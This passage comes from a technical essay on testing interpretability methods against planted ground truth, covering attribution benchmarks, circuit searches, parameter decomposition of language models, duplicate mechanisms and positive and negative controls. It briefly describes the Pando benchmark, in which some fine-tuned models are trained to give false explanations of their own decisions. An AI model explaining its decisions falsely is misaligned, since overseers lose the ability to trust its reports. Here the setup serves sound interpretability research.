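The improvement fits the theory that removal-based searches pick arbitrarily among the inputs to an OR. But the combined version of Edge Pruning averages two separately trained masks, and averaging tends to reduce random variation even in networks without ORs.

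Deleting the combined circuits also hurt the model's performance more, as the theory predicts. But with ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were only about as faithful as the ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better.

The team also compared its labels with an earlier study of what individual heads do in indirect object identification. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions. For example, the heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect duplicate tokens and from heads that look at the previous token. This agreement is good evidence for the labels because the head descriptions came from other work.

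### When different rules get the same attributions

Input attribution has a related problem. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output as inputs change one at a time from baseline to actual values, across all possible orders. With two inputs, each changes first in one order and last in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of its restoration effect and its removal effect.

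For the product xy at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the first input to change has an effect of 0 and the second has an effect of 1, so each input gets ½ when averaged over both orders. (x + y)/2 gives the same attributions, because each input has an effect of ½ in either order. OR does too, because the first input to change has an effect of 1 and the second has an effect of 0.

Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, doesn't distinguish the product from the average either. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the derivative of xy with respect to x is y, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages ½.

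An attribution method can therefore give the correct Shapley values for a planted product without showing that the rule is a product. Testing more inputs helps, because at (2, 1) the Shapley values are 1 and 1 for the product but 1 and ½ for (x + y)/2. A method could also report the interaction between the inputs separately.

### XAI-TRIS

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested 16 attribution methods on images with planted shapes. The shapes are T or L tetrominoes, each made of four square blocks, on backgrounds of random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. A good method should highlight the shapes' pixels.

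| Task | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| Linear | Whether the image has a T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape scales the background pixels |
| Rigid | Whether the image contains a T or an L, moved and rotated at random |
| Exclusive-or | Whether a T and an L, each added or subtracted, have the same sign |

"Multiplicative" here describes how the researchers made the images. The class depends on which shape is present and isn't a product of two inputs. The shape reduces the size of the background values, which average zero, so it changes how much a pixel varies but not its mean, and a linear classifier can't detect that change.

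The exclusive-or task involves an interaction, because neither shape's sign predicts the class by itself. If importance were defined one pixel at a time, no pixel would be important. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting pixels that are connected to the class by construction.

No method was best overall, and the results depended heavily on the task, the background and the type of network. Most methods did better on the multiplicative task than on the rigid one. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the signal each neuron responds to, did well on the linear task and best on exclusive-or, but worse when the shapes moved. The researchers attribute the exclusive-or result to these methods' tendency to learn both shapes in full, which suits a task where both appear in every image at fixed positions.

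The researchers also tried simple edge detectors that ignore the network. With smoothed noise, one of these outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on the rigid and exclusive-or tasks. On exclusive-or, the networks classified almost every image correctly, so low accuracy doesn't explain the poor attributions.

The team adjusted the visibility of the shapes in each task until the networks reached at least 80% accuracy, which made the shapes far more visible in the rigid task than in the linear one. Differences between the tasks therefore can't be attributed to interactions alone.

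Smoothed noise usually made attributions worse. Smoothing makes the noise in nearby pixels similar, so a network can use a background pixel to estimate the noise in a pixel that belongs to a shape and then subtract it. The network uses the background pixel even though it is unrelated to the class. Clark and colleagues count any importance assigned to that pixel as an error because they want attributions to identify features related to the class. Someone who wanted to know what the network uses would count the same attribution as correct. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) used the same benchmark, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions.

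### Defining the right answer by intervention

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) change one component of the input and treat the resulting change in the network's output as that component's true importance.

Their image task uses silhouettes of artificial birds with parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Removing a part from a real photograph leaves a gap unlike anything the network saw in training. The artificial birds avoid this because the training data include birds with missing parts. The researchers also turn each silhouette's outline into a sequence of distances from its centre, which gives them a time-series task. For tabular data, they use three numbers between 0 and 1 and the rule

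0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

Here they lower one number by 0.01 instead of removing it completely.

They tested nine methods, though not all on every type of data. One of their scores measures the overlap between a method's attributions and the true importances, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Birds | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
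| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not tested | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

The other two methods, both variants of T-SHAP, scored 0.386 and 0.424 on time series. The ranking also depended on the metric. On the birds, LIME ranked last by overlap but first by a measure of how well a method separates important regions from unimportant ones.

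The gradient's near-perfect result on tabular data results mostly from how the researchers defined importance. They defined an input's "true" importance as the effect of changing it by 0.01, and a gradient gives the effect of a very small change in one input. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, instead measure effects relative to a baseline of zero.

The definition also changes one component at a time, so it has the same problem with AND and OR as the circuit searches. If every input to the tabular rule is 0 or 1, the rule reduces to x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃). Without x₁, the left side can't exceed 0.375. With x₁ and either of the others, it is at least 0.625. For a network that follows the rule exactly, there are at least three candidates for the right answer at (1, 1, 1):

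| Definition of importance | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of setting the input to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Effect of lowering the input by 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the equivalent of the top row for the birds and the bottom row for tabular data. Exact Shapley values would match neither.

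## Whether success on toy tasks carries over to language models

Researchers have used parameter decomposition on small language models. Nobody knows the correct decomposition of a language model, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the network performs with most of its components switched off. This evidence may show that the method works, in that its components reproduce and control the network's behaviour. It is harder to show that the method's assumption is true and the network consists of parts it uses only some of the time. Training pushes the components to reproduce the network's outputs, so they may do this fairly well even if the network has no such parts.

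In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They then split 24 of its weight matrices into rank-one components, about 10,000 of which were in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had any importance at a given position in a text.

The researchers assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise nobody could decompose it. They also note that parameter decomposition has found known mechanisms in toy models, though a footnote adds that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in larger networks. Much of the toy-model evidence comes from two earlier papers whose test models included the compressed computation network, for which the ground truth is incomplete.

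### How much performance survives

A language model's loss measures how little probability it gives to the actual next token. Bushnaq and colleagues convert a decomposed model's loss into "pretraining compute recovered" by finding the point in training when the original model had the same loss. Training took 100,000 steps of equal size, so a score of 26.9% means the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 26,900 steps.

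The third column below converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token.

| Components left on | Loss | Probability of correct token | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Each scaled by a random amount between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
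| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

The 82.4% result doesn't test sparsity, because every component is on and only the small difference between the original weights and the sum of the components is missing. In the 26.9% row, a component with no importance is on average still half on. Only the last three rows, with 8% to 12%, test whether a few components are enough.

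These percentages make the damage look worse than it is, because loss falls slowly late in training. The last 73% of the original model's training reduced its loss by only 0.13. But the comparison also understates the damage in one way, because the original model's learning rate was still high 27% of the way through. A model given only that much training, with its learning rate lowered on a schedule to match, would normally reach a lower loss.

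The researchers didn't train directly on the settings in the last three rows. They say that doing so makes almost perfect scores easy to get but allows the components to reproduce the outputs without capturing the original computation. A high score on those rows would therefore be weak evidence by itself.

### Problems that the toy models missed

Training the components to withstand random removals was enough in many toy models. Applying the same training to language models revealed several problems. An optimiser that chose which unimportant components to remove, and by how much, could raise the error above that of random guessing. Random sampling had missed these harmful combinations.

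The new method therefore also trains against removals chosen to do the most damage. This helped only up to a point. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components destroys the model's predictions.

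Bushnaq and colleagues use an example from computation in superposition to argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every such attack. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add noise of +0.01 or −0.01 to an output. Most of the noise cancels, so the total is typically around 0.1. If an optimiser removes only the negative contributions, the total is about 0.5. To limit this kind of selective removal, the researchers evaluate the method with an optimiser that must make the same removals across a whole batch of texts. They don't have a satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

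The way components are removed also affects which circuit a method finds. For a prompt where the model has to close an angle bracket, 14 components were enough to predict the bracket when the others were switched off, but the prediction failed completely when an optimiser chose how far to switch the others on. On a slightly shorter version of the prompt, a search that used this stricter test kept 162 components.

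A component also sometimes did two unrelated jobs, one when the activations pointed along its input direction and another when they pointed against it. To encourage such components to split, the researchers added a penalty on frequently used components. They also revised an earlier toy result. The stochastic method's excessive splitting under a strong sparsity penalty largely disappeared once they stopped the method from scaling components by negative amounts.

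One result from the toy models did carry over. When the team varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, the decomposition always used between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of entries that transcoders used grew with the size of their dictionaries. The stable count is some evidence for the assumption, because the experimenter's choice of capacity didn't determine it, though the strength of the sparsity penalties could still have influenced it.

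### Decomposing a model on a few examples

A decomposition can satisfy several of the method's requirements without describing the network at all. For example, it could contain an invented component for each input that produces the right output and is marked as important only on that input. One more component, never marked as important, could make the total equal the original weights. Each input would then need only one important component, but the decomposition would just be a lookup table. Testing other combinations of components would expose this, because the invented components interfere with each other when several are on.

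Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, encountered a similar problem. They first decomposed a toy transformer with two attention layers, trained on sequences in which a special token appeared twice. The model had to predict the token that followed the first appearance. To do this, the first layer has to store information about the preceding token at the position just after the first special token. The second layer then has to attend from the final special token to that position and copy the identity of the token there.

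The decomposition recovered this circuit, using one component in each matrix except the one that carries the token's identity, where it used 11. Its outputs matched the original network's almost exactly, but its first-layer attention patterns differed noticeably. The researchers say it is hard to establish the right answer even for small transformers, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations.

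They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. With so few examples, the decomposition could write the answers directly into the last layer instead of finding the original mechanism. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of layers at a time, so that no invented component could rely on the others. They found 96 active components. Removing a few directions from the first feedforward layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport but had little effect on its recall of other facts.

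*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) also explains a narrow set of inputs, but it includes ordinary text in training. The method has to explain the target inputs with a few components. For ordinary text, a catch-all component containing the rest of the weights stays on.

One of their toy tests reused the compressed computation network. They targeted three of its 100 inputs and recovered three components in the incoming weights. This shows the method can isolate a chosen part of a decomposition, but even random incoming weights would split this way.

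The evidence from language models is more informative. One experiment decomposed a 12-layer model on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". Deleting the components specific to one prompt stopped the model from completing it and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged. A decomposition trained without ordinary text also reproduced the two completions, but deleting its components caused widespread damage.

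The researchers then swapped the output directions of components specific to the two prompts, in two places in the network. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training hadn't optimised for swaps, and the researchers tried only these two pairs. The result is strong evidence that the components carry the two associations, but weaker evidence about the rest of the network. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit.

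They also decomposed the earlier study's four-layer model on CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. A model made only of the resulting 1,638 components still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on other languages. Deleting individual components specific to CSS had the opposite effect.

Whether a network has one correct set of components is less clear. Decomposing the four-layer model on the two Python prompts produced 77 components, but the same prompts use at least 1,708 components in the full decomposition. The first number is smaller partly because components that always act together on the target prompts can merge. Full decompositions from different random seeds also agreed only partly. Matched components had average cosine similarities of 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this disagreement is harmless,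 because a mechanism of rank two or more can split into rank-one components in many ways.

### Duplicate mechanisms

Christensen and Smith deleted the entire feedforward layer where editing the basketball fact worked best, and GPT-2 still gave the right answer. They concluded that the fact wasn't stored there. But if the network stored the fact in two places, deleting one copy would have the same result.

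Parameter decomposition can miss duplicate mechanisms because it tries to use as few components as possible. Suppose mechanisms A and B can each produce the answer, and running both gives the same output as running either one. The method can mark A as important and B as unimportant. The output is then correct however much of B remains, so even a test that chooses the most harmful removals won't show that the method missed B. That test does catch two components that cancel each other out, because removing only one of them changes the output.

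Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers that copies a number from 1 to 15. During training, they randomly switched off each layer 40% of the time but always left at least one on, so each layer had to learn to copy the number by itself. The model's final projection has no such duplicate.

The test deletes a component from the full network and, separately, from a reduced network made only of the components that the decomposition marked as active. A duplicate can compensate in the full network, so the output barely changes, but the duplicate is missing from the reduced network, so the deletion does more damage. The test flags a component if deleting it raises the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full network and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

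This test flagged many attention components in the toy model, so the decomposition had missed their duplicates. It also flagged some components in the CSS decomposition, which the researchers treat as preliminary evidence that it missed duplicates too. The numpy and pandas decomposition appeared complete, but the test could have missed duplicates that compensated only partly for a deletion. Many deletions in that model did more damage to the full network than to the reduced one, and the test detects a duplicate only when it compensates almost fully.

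The toy model is useful because it breaks one of the method's assumptions in a known way. A decomposition could pass every test on toy models without duplicate mechanisms and still miss half of the mechanisms behind a behaviour in a language model. Someone using that decomposition to erase a fact could leave behind a copy that still produces it.

### Planted rules in a larger model

*Pando*, a benchmark by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), uses Gemma 2, a language model with about two billion parameters, but trains a rule into it. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of the model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy learned a random decision tree that used one to four of the fields.

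Each path through a tree is a conjunction, such as "logging is off AND risk is above 70". The rules can involve stronger interactions than this, because the researchers required each rule to answer "yes" between 40% and 60% of the time. If two fields each have two equally common values, an AND of them would answer "yes" only a quarter of the time, so it wouldn't qualify. The only rules that depend on both fields and do qualify are exclusive-or and its opposite. Rules with numeric fields can involve weaker interactions, since the threshold may differ between branches.

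Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest weren't trained to explain their decisions. This matters because an interpretability tool isn't needed if the model will state its rule. For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs, the model's answers, and the output of at most one tool, then proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs.

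The first three columns of results show how often these predictions matched the model's answers. The last column gives the F1 score for how well the proposed rules identified the decisive fields, for models without training in explanation.

| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Decisive fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
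| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| None, but assumes a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |

Relevance patching is related to gradient attribution, and the logit lens translates intermediate activations into predicted tokens. Only the two gradient-based tools consistently helped. The last row shows a program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without using the network's internals. Its accuracy was close to that of the gradient-based tools, so knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as seeing the gradients. Relevance patching was still clearly better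 at identifying the decisive fields.

Exclusive-or is less of a problem for these gradients than for the attributions described earlier, where the two inputs' shares cancelled. Flipping either input changes the answer, and Zhong and colleagues summed the gradients' magnitudes, which can't cancel. They also found that whether a field was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores for individual fields, but at most 2.3% for the autoencoders and the logit lens. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule.

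Most of the tools, as used, didn't help predict the models' decisions, but the models may still have sparse features or circuits. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, an existing collection made for the original Gemma 2 models, so their dictionaries might have had no entries for the new rules. The researchers also don't claim that the fine-tuned models encode explicit trees. The answer key identifies the fields that determine the output but not how the network combines them. *Pando* is therefore a good test of input attribution, but it doesn't provide a known circuit for a circuit-finding method to recover.

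### Scoring methods on real models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a mechanistic interpretability benchmark, compares methods on language models with no planted mechanisms. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

One part of the benchmark swaps activations between inputs to test whether a method can locate a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. A supervised method that learns directions from such swaps did best, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons.

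This is evidence against using those autoencoders to locate variables, but it doesn't refute the assumption that activations are sparse sums. On SynthSAEBench, whose creators say it reproduces several patterns seen in language models, the autoencoders made many mistakes even though the data satisfied that assumption exactly. The supervised method's success doesn't establish the assumption either, since it only shows that some directions carry the chosen variables.

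The other part tests circuits. If m measures how strongly a network prefers the right answer to the answer for a different input, the faithfulness of a circuit is

(m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full network) − m(empty circuit))

A faithfulness score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a network with every part replaced, and 1 means that it matches the full network. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, each calculated over many circuit sizes. The first rewards higher scores, so 1.2 counts as better than 1. The second penalises any distance from 1, which suits someone who wants to explain everything the network does, including the parts that hurt its performance. Methods based on attribution or on training a mask did best.

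Both measures can miss duplicates, as other faithfulness tests can. The benchmark also includes a model trained, with an approach based on InterpBench, to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification. For this model, the researchers can score how well a method separates the circuit's connections from the rest, so a method would lose points for ranking a real connection too low. They can't calculate this score for the other models.

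## How to match a task to the structure a method claims to recover

The compressed computation model failed as a test of parameter decomposition because nobody had first checked how the network reached its low loss. A safer procedure has five steps:

1. State the method's assumption as a property of the network that could turn out to be false.
2. Choose a task whose cheapest solution has that property.
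3. Check the trained network for the property without using the method.
4. Add a positive control, which has the property, and a negative control, which lacks it.
5. Run the method on both and score it.

### Before running the method

A method's assumption should be stated as a claim that an experiment could show to be false, such as "On most inputs, you could delete three quarters of the hidden weights without changing the output." "The network consists of mechanisms" is a poor statement of an assumption, because it is true of any network if a mechanism can be anything. The claim has to be about the network rather than the task, since a network can lack the structure of its task.

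A separable rule allows separate modules but does not require them, so the second step is to compare the training penalty on the intended solution with the penalty on at least one alternative. Training tends to favour solutions with small weights or low activity, depending on which penalties are used. If the penalties on the solutions are equal, as they were for the two ways of computing x² + y² under weight decay, the task gives no reason to expect the intended solution.

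Even then, training may find something else, so the third step is to look. There are four main kinds of check:

- A baseline loss is the lowest loss a network could reach without the structure. Beating it is good evidence only if nothing else could have lowered the loss. In the compressed computation model, a correction term in the labels did.
- A hand-built solution shows that the structure would work in a network of this size, but not that the trained network uses it.
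- A weight analysis shows which inputs can influence which outputs.
- An intervention shows whether a part does the job that the experimenter expects.

For input attribution, the experimenter also has to decide which features to treat as the ground truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the network's prediction. To test whether a method describes the network, the experimenter has to compare the method's attributions with the features that influence the prediction, so the test should use the network's own outputs.

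| Method | Assumed structure | Suitable task | Unsuitable task | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | The weights are a sum of components, few of which the network needs on any one input | Several functions of separate inputs, few active at a time | One product of all the inputs, all of them always active | Trace the paths from inputs to outputs, then remove neurons and see which outputs change |
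| Sparse autoencoder | Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions | Sums of chosen directions, with each feature often appearing alone | A value that moves around a circle | Generate the activations directly, or change a trained network's activations along one direction and see whether the output changes as expected |
| Circuit search | A few parts carry out the behaviour, and each has a measurable effect by itself | A planted circuit with one route to the answer | Two routes, either of which is enough | Remove the parts in every combination |
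| Input attribution | The effects of the inputs add up | A weighted sum of the inputs | Exclusive-or | Apply the four-point test to the network's outputs |

The squaring task that Chrisman and colleagues designed fits the first row, but it still needs the independent check.

### What a control can rule out

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a positive control in the right order. They asked whether language models copy rare tokens by a different mechanism from common ones. Circuit searches found different circuits for the two, but further tests suggested that these circuits did the same thing. The control mattered because tests that could not detect a difference would have given the same result.

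To rule this out, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. Ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of parts in six trained networks. The team's circuit search and follow-up tests detected this difference when run on the same networks.

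Without a positive control, a finding that something is absent may mean nothing. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a measure of how much of a signal lies along a chosen set of directions. The measure indicated that a signal was absent at a position where it couldn't have detected one. Even a signal known to be present scored lower than a random direction.

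A negative control rules out only the alternative explanation it tests. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This rules out the explanation that zeroing any 12 neurons would cause the same reduction.

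But when Yavuz instead gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other questions, the preference again barely changed. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about the particular question. Yavuz needed this second control to discover this.

Untrained networks are another useful negative control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares classifiers trained on BERT's activations with classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomised copies. The classifiers for every layer of the trained BERT judged the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the classifiers for the randomised copies.

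The test is simple. If b of B randomised networks score at least as high as the real one, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

Twenty randomised networks are therefore enough to give p < 0.05, provided that the real network beats them all.

A method can reject every negative control and still support a weaker conclusion than its users draw. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests the common practice of labelling each entry in a sparse autoencoder by the tokens that tend to follow when it is active. The criterion for accepting a label rejected all 16 meaningless entries the researchers constructed. But removing an accepted entry's contribution from the network's activations hurt predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions for only 45% of the entries, compared with 0.5% of matched controls.

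The labels therefore contain real information, but for more than half the entries, this experiment didn't show that the entry helps the model predict that token. Some of those entries may have had effects that the experiment wasn't sensitive enough to detect.

### Four separate products and one four-way product

Suppose someone wants to test a parameter decomposition method on networks with one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons. The positive task has eight inputs in four pairs, and its four outputs are the products x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈. Each pair is active on a quarter of the examples, independently of the others. The inputs in an active pair are each 1 or −1 at random, and those in an inactive pair are both 0. The negative task has four inputs, which are always 1 or −1, and one output, x₁x₂x₃x₄.

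The first step is to state the property. Here, the hidden weights divide into components that each handle one group of inputs, and the network needs a component only when its group is active.

**Step 2: compare costs.** For inputs that are 1, 0 or −1,

ab = (|a + b| − |a − b|) / 2

Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so a product takes four and the whole task takes 16. When a pair is inactive, its four neurons receive 0 and output 0, so their weights don't affect the network's output. A much smaller layer would make the network more likely to share neurons between pairs.

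The data matter too. If only one pair were active at a time, mixing pairs might incur a lower penalty than separating them, as it did for the diamond-shaped dataset. Here any two pairs are active together on about 6% of examples. Because weight decay may not be enough to separate the pairs, the experimenter could add noise that grows with activity, which produced modules in earlier experiments. Both tasks should have the same noise.

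**The third step is to check both networks.** On the positive task, always answering 0 gives a squared error of ¼ on each output. No sum of separate functions of the inputs does better, because the product is uncorrelated with any such sum. An error near 0 on all four outputs therefore shows that the network computes all four products, but it might still use the same neurons for several of them. The experimenter can test this by tracing the weights from each pair to each output, then removing the neurons that seem to belong to the first pair. If each product has its own neurons, the error on the first output should rise to about ¼ while the others stay near 0.

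On the negative task, the loss alone rules out a division by inputs. The product of four independent inputs is uncorrelated with any function of three or fewer of them, so if no neuron reads all four, the error is at least 1, the same as always answering 0. An error near 0 means at least one neuron reads all four. This argument requires a single hidden layer, because a deeper network could compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in separate modules and then multiply the results. For such a network, the task might not be a negative control.

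A hand-built solution reveals another complication. If s is the sum of the four inputs, their product equals

1 − ReLU(s + 4) + 2ReLU(s + 2) − 2ReLU(s) + 2ReLU(s − 2)

All four neurons receive every input, but on average only two are active. If the property in the first step were only that the network needs few components on any one input, this network would partly satisfy it. The property therefore also has to refer to groups of inputs.

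**Step 4 is to make the controls comparable.** The two sets of networks should be about equally accurate, and the method's settings should be the same for both. *The Model Organism Lottery* gives a similar reason for measuring how strongly each model shows its quirk, since a stronger quirk may be easier to detect whatever the training method. Its main results also exclude some models because their quirks could be detected from inputs and outputs alone.

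The four-point test can identify all four products from the network's outputs alone, so a method should get credit only for assigning the right weights to each product.

**Step 5: score the method.** There are four possible results:

| Network | Method reports components for separate groups of inputs | Method reports no such components |
|---|---|---|
| Four products, confirmed separate | Pass. The method can find this structure in a network like this one. | Failure. The method or its settings are at fault, because the structure is there. |
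| Four-way product, confirmed inseparable | Failure. The method imposes structure, so its pass on the other network is weak evidence. | Pass, but only if the method also passed on the other network. |

The condition in the last cell is necessary because a method that never found anything would pass every negative control. If the check in the third step shows that the four-product network mixes its pairs, the first row doesn't apply, and the experimenter would have to train a different network before scoring the method.

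Results from one network of each kind could be due to chance, so it is better to train many of each and report how often the method accepts networks with the structure and how often it accepts networks without it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses both rates to evaluate a test for simplified models of physical systems. The original test, which required a simplified model to predict its own future, accepted 47 of 72 deliberately wrong models. One of the wrong designs mapped every state to zero, which makes the future easy to predict. When the researchers also required models to preserve certain measurable quantities, the test rejected all 72 wrong models and still accepted all 24 correct ones.

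### When several explanations fit

Even when the structure is present, it may have more than one correct description. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the statistical term "non-identifiability" for cases where several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well.

Its simplest example has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, which both copy X. The output is A OR B. A circuit that contains only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one that contains only B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two are the same size, and no rule that treats A and B alike can decide between them. Interventions can:

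| | Normal output | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with only A | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with only B | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the network every time. If a perfect explanation exists, adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that still fit. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

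The paper distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. One is that the evidence is too weak to favor one explanation over others, which often happens with methods that only predict or correlate. Limiting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. The other is that the network has several sufficient routes to the same output, as in the example, and the remedy is to intervene in more ways.

The exclusive-or network described earlier, which had 85 perfect circuits, wasn't unusual. In another, Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits with a total of 114,230 interpretations.

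Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of ways to match a candidate algorithm to the network's neurons from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search skipped the densest circuits and matched each logic gate to a single neuron when interpreting circuits.

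The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

Language models show something similar. Yavuz tested every subset of 12 selected neurons on questions that require two steps of reasoning, such as naming the capital of the country where a landmark stands. Copying in the neurons' values from a question about the first step often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as the country. Two groups with no neurons in common could each produce this change for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. This was more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

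Several circuits are less of a problem if they all do the same thing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can all reproduce the same behaviour, but this doesn't settle whether they work in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their circuit searches on new samples of the same kind of data. In their largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three resulting circuits. Yet across their models, circuits did about as well on each other's test data as on their own.

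*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits weren't functionally interchangeable. Someone who finds several circuits therefore has to test whether they are equivalent.

The experimenter should list every acceptable answer before running the method on a toy task. In the four-product network, a method might return the four neurons for x₁x₂ as one component or as several rank-one pieces. Both describe the same module, so both should count as correct, but a piece that combines neurons for different products should not.

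### Is the test circular?

One could object that this procedure is circular. If researchers choose only tasks that fit a method, the method will do well, and the results won't show how it performs on networks that don't fit its assumptions.

Tests should also include mismatched tasks as negative controls, on which a good method should report failure. A method can do this by reporting how much of the network's behaviour its best explanation leaves unexplained. If the amount is large, explanations of that form don't suit the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting this error, and stating any restriction on the task or the allowed explanations so that readers can treat the restriction as an assumption instead of a finding.

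This answers only part of the objection, because many methods always return a dictionary, a circuit or a set of scores, so someone has to decide how much error counts as failure. A low error can also be misleading, since sparse autoencoders can reproduce most of the variation in the activations while missing most of the directions that produce it.

Negative controls also test only the mismatches that someone has thought of. A method that correctly rejects the four-way product might still miss duplicate mechanisms. Real networks may also fit an assumption only partly, which two extreme cases can't represent. Intermediate tasks would help. For example, the four products could share inputs, as in x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₄ and x₄x₁, to test whether the method's reported error rises as the parts become harder to separate.

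The most serious gap is that controls don't show whether a language model has the structure. Suppose a method reports structure in 90% of networks that have it and 10% of those that don't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the structure is present by nine. If someone initially gave it a 10% chance, the result would raise this to 50%. This calculation assumes the two rates are the same for language models as for toy models, which the controls can't establish.

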